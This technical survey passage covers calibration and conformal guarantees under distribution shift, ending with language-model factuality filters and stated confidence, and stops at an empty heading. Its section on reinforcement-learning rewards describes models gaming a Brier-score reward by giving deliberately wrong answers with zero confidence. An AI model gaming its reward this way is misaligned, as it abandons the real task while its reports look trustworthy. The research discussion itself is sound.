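A guarantee is possible however much the inputs change if the system doesn't have to answer a minimum share of them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2020 that a system with labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs can keep its error rate low on the target data while rarely abstaining on the source data. They assume that the right answer is a fixed function of the input, from a class of functions with limited VC dimension. Their method looks for target inputs where rules that agree on the source data give different answers, and abstains on those inputs. According to Liu and colleagues, Kalai and Kanade showed in 2021 that abstaining can also make learning under arbitrary covariate shift computationally efficient, given a suitable underlying learning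 algorithm.

This guarantee doesn't limit abstention on the target data, so a system may abstain on all of it. It also gives little protection to rare groups. If the guarantee allows a 2% abstention rate on the source data, the system can abstain on every member of a group that makes up 1% of that data. If the group then grows to 30% of the target population, 30% of people could get no answer.

### When multicalibration carries over

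Multicalibrated probabilities can remain accurate under covariate shift even if nobody knows the target population in advance. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a theorem of this kind. The main step is a short calculation. Let f(X) be the predicted probability and w(X) the weight defined above. Because P(Y given X) is unchanged,

E_target[Y − f(X)] = E_source[w(X) × (Y − f(X))].

The left side is the error in the average prediction for the target population. Suppose the populations differ only in their mix of age bands, so w(X) is constant within each band. If the average prediction is right within each band of the source data, the right side is zero, and so is the error in the target population. The same holds for any other mix of these bands.

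Multiaccuracy is enough for this. Keeping the probabilities calibrated requires multicalibration, because the calculation then has to work separately among the people who receive each predicted value. *Multicalibration Boosting* also cites work by Kim and colleagues (2022) and by Ye and Li (2025), in which multicalibrated predictors matched and often outperformed standard reweighting, overall and in subgroups. One multicalibrated predictor can serve many target populations, whereas reweighting needs new weights for each.

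*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) applies this to estimating how common something is, such as the share of texts on a certain topic. The usual approach measures a classifier's error rates once and uses them to correct its counts elsewhere, but those rates can change under covariate shift. For example, if a language model misreads sarcastic posts, its overall error rate will be higher in a country where sarcasm is more common.

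In a simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while a multicalibrated estimator had almost no bias. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in estimates of employment across US states and in a language model's classification of political texts from four countries. Linder and colleagues caution that the calibration data should cover the main features on which the target populations may differ. For example, calibrating a predictor by age and sex does not protect it against a change in the share of sarcastic posts.

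A shift can also magnify the effect of errors that multicalibration permits in small groups. In Section 5, a tolerance of 0.001 allowed an error of 32 percentage points in a group with 1% of the population. That error could change the average prediction for the source population by only 0.3 points, but by 16 points if the group made up half of the target population.

If the probability of each answer given the input, P(Y | X), changes, calibration on groups defined by inputs alone is no longer enough. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends multicalibration to groups defined by inputs and answers together, which links it to robustness under some of these shifts as well. The user still has to choose groups that match the change.

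### When the mix of known groups changes

Suppose a shared threshold gives 95% coverage for urban patients and 70% for rural patients. If 80% of patients are urban, marginal coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If the urban share drops to 50%, marginal coverage falls to 82.5%, although nothing has changed within either group. Salem and colleagues' shared threshold for language models failed for the same reason when hard questions became more common.

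Bhattacharyya and Barber's group-weighted conformal prediction corrects for a change in the mix of groups between calibration and deployment. If group k makes up a share qₖ of the target population and has nₖ calibration examples, the method gives each of those examples weight qₖ/nₖ. The threshold is the smallest score for which the examples scoring at or below it have a total weight of at least 1−α. The user needs to know the groups' shares of the target population, but not which group a new person belongs to.

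In general, correcting for covariate shift requires estimating weights as a function of the input. Here the user estimates only one number per group, and Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that the loss of coverage is much smaller than the general bound allows. Groups can have few calibration examples as long as there are many groups. But the guarantee is slightly below 1−α, and including the new person's own weight, as weighted conformal prediction does, wouldn't fix this. A group with no calibration examples is treated as having infinite scores, so if such groups make up more than α of the target population, everyone gets an uninformative prediction set.

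The method restores only marginal coverage. In the example, it might raise coverage to 96% for urban and 84% for rural patients. Separate thresholds would give 90% coverage in both groups whatever the mix of urban and rural patients, but each group would need enough labels of its own.

If the shares are uncertain, one option is to allow for every plausible mix. *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) does this in three steps.

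1. Count each group in unlabelled samples of source and target data, and compute Clopper–Pearson intervals for its two shares.
2. Turn these into a range of possible weights for each group. The lowest weight is the lowest target share divided by the highest source share, and the highest weight is the reverse.
3. Include an answer in the prediction set if weighted conformal prediction would include it for any combination of weights in these ranges.

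The ranges are widest for rare groups. Suppose 20 of 1,000 source cases and 170 of 1,000 target cases belong to a group. The estimated weight is 8.5, but 95% intervals for the two shares allow any weight from about 5 to 16.

Shihab and Afrin prove that coverage is at least 1−α minus three terms. The first is the chance, set by the user, that an interval misses the true share. The second measures how much the inputs have changed within groups, and the third measures how much P(Y given X) has changed. Unlabelled data aren't enough to put an upper limit on the second or third term.

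Shihab and Afrin tested the method on language models that judge other models' answers. It predicted whether each verdict was right, so a prediction set could contain "right", "wrong" or both. Across 336 shifts that changed only the mix of groups, the method's coverage averaged 97.3% and fell below the 90% goal in 13. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 95.4% and fell below the goal in 44, but its sets were smaller. When they made its threshold stricter to match the method's set sizes, it fell below the goal in only 16.

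In 336 transfers between real tasks, the method raised average coverage from 88.2% to 96.2%, and its sets contained 1.87 answers on average. These sets were barely informative, because a rule that ignored the data and returned both answers 96.2% of the time and neither otherwise would average 1.92.

### When some answers become more common

Under label shift, separate thresholds for each answer class keep their guarantee. If flu looks the same in winter as in summer, flu patients' scores have the same distribution in both seasons. A threshold set on summer flu patients therefore covers at least 90% of winter flu patients, however common flu becomes. Marginal coverage is an average of the class coverages, so it also stays at 90% or more. A single shared threshold does not keep this guarantee, because its marginal coverage changes with the mix of classes.

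The protection applies to classes and doesn't extend to groups defined by inputs. If the sets cover 95% of younger flu patients and 75% of older ones, coverage for flu patients as a class can still be 90%. If flu then becomes more common one winter, the number of older patients with poor coverage rises.

Calibrated probabilities are less robust than class thresholds. Suppose a disease becomes more common, rising from 10% to 30% of patients. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease for every patient are multiplied by

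(0.30/0.70) / (0.10/0.90) = 3.86.

A patient whose calibrated risk was 50% now has a risk of 79%. If the disease became more common in only one group, a reported risk of 50% would correspond to an actual risk of 79% in that group and still 50% in the others. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) measured such effects on several datasets. When the frequency of the outcome changed in deployment, the gap in average prediction error between groups grew for every method tested.

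### When nothing is known to stay fixed

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines what a hospital can guarantee for each class if any part of the data may have changed. It proves that labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target data are not enough for efficient prediction sets.

The proof compares two possible worlds. Suppose 10% of a hospital's scans now look unfamiliar, and the classifier gives these scans a low probability of a certain disease. Another 2% of scans show the disease in its familiar form. In one world, none of the unfamiliar scans come from patients with the disease, and in the other, all of them do. The scans and the old labelled data are the same in both worlds, so any method that lacks labels for the hospital's current scans must behave identically in both.

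In the second world, 12% of patients have the disease, so 90% coverage requires including it in the prediction sets of at least 10.8% of all patients. The familiar cases can contribute at most 2%, so at least 8.8% must come from the unfamiliar scans. This means the method has to list the disease for at least 88% of those scans. In the first world, all these warnings are unnecessary. Collecting more unlabelled scans doesn't help, because they would look the same in both worlds.

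Pointwise coverage is impossible even within a single population because individual inputs don't recur (Section 2). The classes in this result do recur, so a modest number of target labels would solve the problem. Assuming covariate shift or label shift would also solve it by ruling out one of the worlds. Shihab and Afrin similarly prove that, for yes-or-no questions, any method that guarantees 90% coverage for every possible P(Y given X) must return at least 1.8 of the two answers on average.

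### Auditing with target labels

Han and colleagues' remedy is to label target examples from every class and compute each threshold from them, using the tolerance limit from Section 3. With K classes, each gets a failure probability of δ/(2K). A class with too few labels gets an infinite threshold, so the guarantee always holds. With 60 classes, 90% coverage and δ = 0.05, the smallest usable number of labels per class is the smallest m for which

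0.9ᵐ ≤ 0.05/120,

which is 74. The whole audit therefore needs 4,440 labels, provided that they are spread evenly. If the hospital only wanted to prevent coverage from being too low, 68 per class would do. The factor of 2 reserves half of the failure probability for limiting how far coverage can exceed the goal.

At 74 labels, each threshold is the largest score in its class, so the prediction sets may be much larger than necessary. To estimate every threshold to within ε, the audit needs on the order of

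ε⁻² log K labels per class,

assuming that scores are not too sparse near the thresholds. Han and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate when it fixes equal numbers of labels per class in advance. Detecting a difference of ε in a frequency takes about ε⁻² examples, and the factor log K arises because all K estimates have to be accurate at once. For example, with 60 classes, keeping coverage between 90% and 95% in all of them takes roughly 1,200 labels per class. With 600 classes, it takes about 40% more per class.

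Rare classes also require extra labelling, because a hospital can't select patients by class in advance, as it can by age band, when it learns their class only by labelling them. In a simulation with 345 classes, the audit needed 91 labels in each. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labelling 345 × 91 random examples left 59% of the thresholds infinite.

### How real shifts affect classes

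Han and colleagues also tested six real or simulated shifts without target labels, with a 90% goal. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result for one shared source threshold, then for a separate source threshold for each class.

| Shift | Classes | Marginal coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people (NTU) | 60 | 88% → 88% | 70% → 77% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
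| Human actions, new camera view (NTU) | 60 | 92% → 93% | 80% → 88% | 4.2 → 5.2 |
| Human actions, new dataset (NTU to N-UCLA) | 5 | 50% → 49% | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Corrupted photos (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 84% → 82% | 39% → 67% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Clip art to photos (Office-Home) | 65 | 98% → 97% | 19% → 86% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photos (DomainNet) | 345 | 97% → 95% | 46% → 62% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

On Office-Home, the prediction sets contained the right answer for 98% of examples overall but only 19% in the worst class. An auditor who checked only marginal coverage, the overall figure, would conclude that the system was safer than promised. Separate thresholds raised coverage in the worst class to 86% but made the sets twice as large.

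Separate thresholds didn't always help. On DomainNet, they improved coverage in the worst class but lowered average coverage in the worst tenth of classes from 87% to 78%. When the action-recognition system moved to a different dataset, both kinds of threshold failed completely in at least one class. Han and colleagues point out that one can't tell from the source thresholds alone which outcome to expect.

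A few target labels don't immediately improve on source thresholds. In one test on action recordings of new people, source thresholds achieved 79% coverage in the worst tenth of classes. Ordinary class thresholds achieved 76% with 19 target labels per class and needed about 42 to catch up. The audit's high-confidence guarantee required larger prediction sets than ordinary target thresholds did, 4.4 times as large with 79 labels per class and still 2.25 times as large with 149.

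### Learning where the old model fails

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Section 6) uses fewer target labels. It trains an audit model on some of them to predict whether the old model's answer is right, and calibrates the prediction sets on the rest. Because calibration uses target data, marginal coverage holds under any shift between the old training data and the new population.

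The team tested this on images of possible tumours. The old model was trained on images from one hospital, and 10% of the new images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 target labels, ordinary conformal prediction reached 90% marginal coverage but covered too few of the cases where the old model was unreliable. The audit model improved coverage for these cases with prediction sets of similar size. Retraining the old model on the same labels produced needlessly large sets that didn't distinguish reliable cases from unreliable ones.

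This approach can work with a few hundred labels because all classes share the same audit model. Han and colleagues' audit would need far more to cover many classes, but it guarantees coverage in each of them. The audit model's guarantee applies to groups that it defines itself, such as cases where it gives the old model less than a 70% chance of being right. For the group that truly falls below 70%, guaranteed coverage drops by up to

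(1+α) × (share of all cases that the audit model puts on the wrong side) / (the group's share).

If truly unreliable cases make up 10% of the population and the audit model misplaces 3% of all cases, the loss could be 33 percentage points at the 90% level.

### Adapting as answers arrive

If the true answer becomes known after each prediction, a system can adjust continuously without assuming that anything stays fixed. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the system replaces the fixed α with a working level αₜ and updates it after every case:

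αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. At the 90% level, with a step size γ of 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045 and makes the next set larger. A success raises αₜ by 0.005. The changes balance when one case in ten is a miss.

The proof only needs αₜ to stay within limits. When it falls below 0, the system returns every possible answer, so it can't miss and αₜ rises again. When αₜ exceeds 1, the system returns an empty set, misses, and αₜ falls. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

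average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁ at t = T) / (γT).

If α₁ = 0.1, the numerator can't exceed 0.95 in either direction, so the average miss rate over T cases is within 19/T of the 10% goal. After 1,000 cases, it is within 1.9 percentage points of the goal, even if an adversary chooses the data.

This guarantee applies to the long-run average, not the next case. It allows long periods of poor coverage if good periods offset them, and it doesn't protect rare groups. A group that makes up 1% of cases has about ten members in every 1,000, and the system could miss all of them while keeping its overall miss rate at 10%.

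Running a separate update for each group solves this in the long run, but it works slowly for rare groups. For a group with a 1% share, it takes about 100,000 cases to bring the limit down to 1.9 points. The updates also require the true answer for each of the group's members. If the system's own decisions determine who gets a follow-up test, the missing answers may be the ones that would have revealed its errors.

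## Adding guarantees to language-model answers

A language model writes free text, so an answer can be partly right, and nobody can list all the possible answers. To get a guarantee, an engineer must first choose what to check using labelled examples: whether a claim is true, whether a whole answer is free of errors, or whether one of several attempts is right. The engineer can then apply the methods from earlier sections without retraining the model.

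### What to fix before calibrating

A guarantee applies only to the population of prompts used for calibration, so a hospital that calibrates on doctors' questions has no guarantee for patients' questions. The hospital also has to decide whether a group consists of the people who ask or the people the answers describe. An assistant could work equally well for male and female users and still make more mistakes about little-known women than about famous men.

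Someone also has to decide what counts as a correct answer, and that choice determines what the guarantee means. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues deliberately leave it open in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024), where their method accepts any yes-or-no label. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024), Liu and Wu count a claim as correct if Wikipedia supports it, so a true fact that is missing from a short article can count as an error. Even with the same definition, a person, a software test and another language model can label the same answer differently.

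Finally, the system has to stay the same. A new model version changes the answers and their scores, and a new system prompt, sampling temperature or method of scoring confidence can change either or both. When the answers change, the old labels describe answers that the system no longer gives.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced conformal factuality, which removes claims from an answer until the rest is likely to be entirely correct. As Liu and Wu describe it, the method needs a confidence score for each claim. One way to score a claim is to ask the model the same question several more times and count how often the claim reappears.

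1. For each of n calibration prompts, let the model write an answer, and split the answer into separate claims.
2. Score each claim and label it true or false.
3. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there is none.
4. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest recorded value as the threshold.
5. For a new prompt, delete every claim with a score at or below the threshold.

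This is split conformal prediction with one score per answer. With probability at least 1−α, the highest-scoring false claim in a new answer scores at or below the threshold, so the filter deletes all the false claims.

Suppose a model writes this short biography of a scientist:

| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 0.95 | Yes |
| She was born in Vienna | 0.85 | Yes |
| She won a national prize in 1987 | 0.70 | No |
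| She taught in Graz | 0.60 | Yes |
| She had three children | 0.30 | No |

If this were a calibration answer, its recorded value would be 0.70. A labeller could find that value by checking claims from the highest score down and stopping at the first false one.

Now suppose this answer is new, and the engineer has 99 calibration answers and a 90% target. The threshold is the 90th smallest recorded value, say 0.75. The filter keeps the first two claims, which are both true, but also deletes the true claim about Graz. With a threshold of 0.65, it would keep the false claim about the prize, and the whole answer would count as a miss.

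The filtered answer works like a prediction set containing every full account of the facts in which its claims are true. Deleting claims makes this set larger. An empty answer is compatible with any account, so it corresponds to the uninformative set, which contains them all. If a group had too few calibration answers to give it a finite threshold of its own, it would get only empty answers.

Requiring every remaining claim to be true is demanding for long answers. The biographies in Liu and Wu's main experiment contain 24 or 35 claims on average, depending on the model, and a single confident error spoils the whole answer. Liu and Wu report that Cherian, Gibbs and Candès changed the objective so that the filter keeps at least a given proportion of the claims. A filter that always keeps half of an answer can't also guarantee 90% for every prompt, so the guarantee has to be weaker where the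 model knows little. Their method can also use the quantile regression from Section 4 to protect groups, but they tested it with only five groups, which didn't overlap.

### Biographies of little-known people

Liu and Wu tested many overlapping groups. They had two small models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, write biographies of 8,541 people who appear in a collection of real Google queries. They used 80% of the people for calibration and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

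They grouped the people by sex or gender, region, whether they played professional sport, whether they had an entry in the film database IMDb, and how many properties they had in Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. The number of properties roughly measures how much information about someone is available online. Grouping by single attributes and by pairs gave 77 groups, each with at least 5% of the test set.

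Liu and Wu first calibrated the probability that each claim is true, starting from a score of how often the claim reappeared in four further biographies. The table shows the typical calibration error (root mean square) for Llama, in percentage points.

| Method | Uses groups? | Error over all claims | Error in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 57 | 65 |
| Binning | No | 9 | 28 |
| Patching | Yes | 2 | 12 |
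| Platt scaling | No | 1.5 | 24 |
| Logistic regression with groups | Yes | 1.2 | 8 |

After Platt scaling, the probabilities looked almost perfect overall but were off by 24 points in the worst group, people from Europe or the Middle East with fewer than 25 Wikidata properties. For both language models, the five groups that gained most from the group methods all consisted of people with few Wikidata properties. These results are direct evidence that ordinary calibration can fail for people about whom little is written, and that labelled examples from such groups can correct much of the error.

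Group methods helped less when Liu and Wu filtered whole biographies. They tried a single shared threshold and a quantile regression that predicts a threshold from the scores of the claims in each biography. For people with few Wikidata properties, the regression's coverage differed from the 90% target by 5.6 points for Llama and 6.6 for Mistral. Adding the groups to the regression reduced these errors to 1.7 and 1.2 points. Coverage got slightly worse for some other groups, and among the five Llama groups where it worsened most, the average error rose from 1.8 to 2.7 points.

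Much of the remaining error could be due to chance. A group with 5% of the test set has about 85 biographies, and even if its true coverage were exactly 90%, measured coverage would be off by 2.6 points on average. The results for individual groups also don't show whether coverage was too low, which leaves false claims in, or too high, which deletes true ones.

The gains are smaller partly because each biography provides only one example for the filter but dozens for claim probabilities. Liu and Wu had about 165,000 Llama claims for calibration but only about 6,800 biographies. When they repeated the test on a separate list of 683 people, the group methods still improved the probabilities but no longer improved group coverage. With 137 people in each test set, a 5% group has about seven members, so one miss changes its measured coverage by 14 points.

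### Choosing among several attempts

A system can also generate several answers and return a set of them, instead of deleting claims from one answer. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) aim for a set that contains at least one correct answer with probability 1−α. This guarantee is weaker than that of conformal factuality, because the other answers in the set can be wrong and the user has to find the right one.

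Conditional Factuality Control uses a second model to score each answer, with lower scores for better answers. For each calibration prompt, the method records the lowest score among the correct answers. It then uses the quantile regression from Section 4 to predict a threshold from a prompt's estimated difficulty, so hard prompts get a looser threshold than easy ones.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with five attempts per problem and a 95% target. The groups are five equal bins of estimated difficulty.

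| Method | Coverage | Coverage in the worst group | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.7 |
| Fixed number of top answers (here one) | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.0 |
| Conditional threshold, shortened sets | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.4 |
| Stricter conditional threshold, full sets | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.6 |

The conditional threshold raised coverage in the worst group by almost nine points to 88.5%, still more than six points below the target. Returning a single answer covered only two points less in that group, gave higher coverage overall, and is much easier to use. A learned threshold without the conformal correction also reached 88.5% in the worst group.

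Ye and colleagues used difficulty and its square as features, so the theorem's 95% guarantee applies to populations reweighted by a quadratic function of difficulty, not to each difficulty bin. To extend it to the bins, they would have to add each bin to the regression as a group.

Shortening the sets also weakens the guarantee. The shortened version drops every answer generated after the best-scoring one, even those that met the threshold. On TriviaQA, a dataset of general-knowledge questions, this reduced coverage from 79.6% to 76.2%, against a target of 80%.

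No threshold can help if every sampled answer is wrong. On TriviaQA, coverage in the hardest group was 65.1% with a shared threshold and 76.3% with each of three adaptive methods. The three methods probably hit the same ceiling because none of the sampled answers to the remaining questions was right. Ye and colleagues also offer a high-confidence guarantee, but it covers only the population as a whole. In their simulations they set δ to 0.90, so by their theorem the guarantee would hold with a probability of only 10%.

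### Probabilities for groups of prompts

Many users need a probability that an answer is right, not a set of answers. Detommaso and colleagues start with a simple score: they ask the model whether its answer is true or false and compare the probabilities that it gives to the two words. They then apply multicalibration, which requires groups. A table of patients has columns for age and sex, but a prompt has no such columns, so they create groups in two ways:

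- **Clustering.** A text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar numbers.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** A language model answers questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or requires high-school knowledge. Each question defines a group, and the groups can overlap.

To reduce overfitting in the patching algorithm from Section 5, Detommaso and colleagues use larger cells, each containing every example in a group whose probability is above or below some value. They fit a curve to each cell rather than shifting all its probabilities by the same amount, and stop when the error on held-out examples no longer falls. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, this method had a mean squared error of 0.225 when the groups were made by clustering prompts. The original patching algorithm had an error of 0.252, and ordinary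 calibration, which fits a single curve to all prompts, had an error of 0.228. The new method clearly improved on patching, but using groups reduced the error only slightly compared with ordinary calibration.

*Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) tested the same algorithms on computer code. Three models wrote ten solutions to each programming problem, about 171,000 in total. A solution counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem. The groups were based on programming language, code length and code complexity.

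Campos and colleagues measured success with a skill score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a system that always reports the overall success rate. The abstract gives gains of 1.03 over the model's raw token likelihoods and 0.37 over ordinary calibration. The 0.37 gain is not typical, since the method of Detommaso and colleagues gained an average of 1.07 over raw likelihoods but only 0.20 over Platt scaling across the eight combinations of model and benchmark in the detailed results.

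The largest gain over Platt scaling, 0.58, was for a model that usually produced either correct code or none at all, so grouping by code length probably revealed many of its failures. Without this case, the average gain is 0.15. The original patching algorithm did worse than Platt scaling in seven of the eight cases. A linear regression on the raw score and the groups did about as well as the best multicalibration method.

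Averages understate the benefit for some groups. For one model's solutions in the programming language Rust, the typical error was 75 percentage points for raw likelihoods, 50 after Platt scaling and 19 after multicalibration. In Lua, multicalibration didn't improve on Platt scaling. The benchmark has only about 43 problems per language, so these figures are rough.

### Whether the groups contain the right people

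Groups that predict errors well may not be the groups someone wants to protect. Detommaso and colleagues tested this by forming groups from yes-or-no questions and measuring calibration within 16 true subject areas of the MMLU exam. The table shows the mean squared calibration error.

| Subject | Original score | One curve for all prompts | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
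| Religion | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| Average of 16 subjects | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.023 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration, which doesn't use groups. On religion questions, the typical error was still about 25 percentage points after multicalibration. Simple binning did better, with a squared error of 0.033. The groups apparently didn't isolate the religion questions with similar errors.

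A team that wants to protect a topic should therefore define a group for it and check a sample of the assignments by hand. If a language model assigns the prompts, its answers are a proxy for true membership and carry the risks described in Section 6. The model may also be worst at recognising the topics it knows least about. This is less of a problem for programming languages, because software can usually identify the language from the code.

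The other groupings have gaps too. Ye and colleagues' difficulty bins protect hard prompts as a whole, but a small topic within the hardest bin could still have poor coverage. Liu and Wu included only people with a Wikidata entry, so their results don't cover more obscure people. None of these experiments grouped prompts by who wrote them, so they can't show whether the methods work equally well for, say, native speakers and people writing in a second language.

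### Empty answers

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. As with abstention in Section 7, a system can meet its target in a small group by returning empty answers for most of that group. Liu and Wu report how many biographies remained non-empty overall, but not for each group.

Deletion is especially harmful when claims depend on each other, as the steps of a proof do. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on maths problems. Once the target reached 60%, a very large share of the filtered solutions were incomplete.

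Their alternative to the filter keeps or rejects whole answers. It draws 20 answers to a prompt, multiplies the confidence scores of the claims in each, and keeps the answers whose product is above a calibrated threshold. It then returns one of these at random or abstains. It is more likely to abstain when fewer answers pass, and always abstains when none do. At high targets, this method gave complete solutions to maths problems more often than the filter did.

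It still counts abstentions as correct, so it doesn't solve the problem of what a success means. On biographies, the answers it did give were slightly less likely to be error-free than the filter's. The guarantee is also only marginal.

### Changes after calibration

Users soon ask questions that the calibration set didn't include. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to sort customer messages. They changed the topics, the frequency of each answer or the list of options, and let the models abstain. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among the answers given.

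The best method, a learned risk score with a certified threshold, exceeded this limit in three to five of the 27 tests of each model. Conformal prediction sets exceeded it in nine to fourteen when the system answered only if the set contained a single option. These results don't contradict the conformal theorem, which guarantees coverage but doesn't limit selective risk (Section 7).

Monitoring can catch some of these changes. One test compares how often the model predicts each answer with how often it did so earlier. It detected 95–99% of the shifts in answer frequencies, which detectors based on confidence or on the text had missed. But a rare group contributes few prompts to such a test, so a change that affects only that group could go unnoticed.

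A model update can break the guarantee even if the prompts stay the same. Saeed and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated fine-tuning reduced coverage before it reduced accuracy, so a team that checks only accuracy after an update could miss the problem. To restore the guarantee, the team has to generate new answers to the calibration prompts, label them and compute new thresholds. This takes little work when software tests supply the labels, but a lot when experts have to read every answer.

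The context around a question also affects coverage. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that wrong answers from peers cut coverage from 90% to 74%.

### When the judge is wrong

Experts are expensive, so researchers often let a language model label the answers. Liu and Wu used Llama 2 7B Chat to check claims against Wikipedia, including claims that the same model had written. Emmenegger and colleagues used GPT-5.4. The conformal guarantee then concerns the judge's verdicts, and the true coverage satisfies only

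true coverage ≥ 1 − α − P(the judge approves a filtered answer that contains a false claim).

If the judge approves a false claim for 3% of all prompts, a 90% guarantee becomes 87%. If all these mistakes fell within a group that makes up 5% of prompts, the guarantee for that group could drop by as much as 60 points. Mistakes could plausibly be concentrated in this way for little-known people, since the judge has few sources to check against. Mistakes are also more likely in long answers. If a filtered answer has ten claims, and each has a 1% chance of being false and still approved, up to 10% of such answers are affected.

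Human checks are most useful where the judge is least reliable. A team can draw a random sample of non-empty filtered answers about members of the group and have experts check every remaining claim. If a sample of 29 answers contains no false claims, the team can be 95% confident that at least 90% of the group's non-empty answers contain none, by the calculation in Section 3. This check doesn't depend on the judge, and empty answers can't improve the result. The result applies only to the current version of the system and to prompts like those in the sample. The team should also report how often the group receives an empty answer.

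## Confidence that a language model states itself

Many users ask a language model how sure it is instead of calibrating its scores on labelled answers. The probability it writes in reply is its stated confidence. Getting this number takes only a few extra words of output and no access to the model's internals. Developers have begun to train models to state their confidence accurately, but such training can make stated confidence accurate on average and still leave it inaccurate for groups that were rare in the training data or missing from it.

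### Three signals of confidence

One signal of a language model's confidence is the probability it computes for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the confidence in that answer. In free text, token probabilities are harder to interpret because they also reflect the choice of wording. A second signal is agreement among repeated answers, as in Liu and Wu's claim scores (Section 8). Asking several times multiplies the computation required, and a model that always repeats the same mistake looks certain. A third signal is the confidence that the model states in its answer.

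Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence in small open-weight models. The table shows the expected calibration error, in percentage points, for five models on MMLU-Pro, the ten-option exam from Section 7. This error is calculated by grouping answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

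| Model | Accuracy | Error of token probability | Error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 49.7 | 78.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 31.5 | 67.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 19.2 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 8.5 | 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 12.5 | 70.7 |

On four easier tasks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probability, or better. The models were most overconfident on the task where they were least accurate, which suggests they may also be overconfident about groups they rarely saw.

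Both signals also depend on technical choices. Token probability can mean the raw probability of the chosen letter or its share of the probability given to all valid letters, and switching between the two changed the calibration error by 15 points on average. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of its answers on a sentiment task, which an average over just those answers would not show.

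A signal can be well calibrated without depending on the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated an estimator that reports how easy each question is and ignores what the model answered. Its calibration error was close to zero, and it scored a right answer above a wrong one in 83% of pairs (a measure called AUROC, where chance is 50%). But if a model answers "Vienna" on one attempt and "Graz" on the next, such an estimator gives both the same confidence. The team also tested ten real estimators, including stated confidence, on 11 models. Most of the estimators' scores barely changed when the meaning of the answer changed.

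### Rewarding truthful probabilities

Developers can train stated confidence with reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many questions and training makes high-reward responses more likely. A common penalty is the Brier score, (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

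p(1−c)² + (1−p)c² = p(1−p) + (c−p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on c, and the second is smallest when c = p, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.41 for stating 0.9, so the exaggeration adds 0.16 to the penalty.

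The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has no penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a small Qwen model with only this reward, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four datasets. Adding 1 for each right answer fixes this. If a model's answer has probability p of being right and it states p as its confidence, its expected reward is then p − p(1−p) = p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

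The balance between the correctness reward and the Brier penalty matters. If the penalty counts double, a truthful model expects a score of p − 2p(1−p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so it does better on these hard questions. Tan and colleagues ran a test in which they removed some of the source text that the model needed. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The single penalty hardly changed accuracy. A badly balanced reward could therefore make a model stop trying to answer correctly for the groups it serves worst, while its stated confidence still appeared well calibrated.

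### How little a rare group counts

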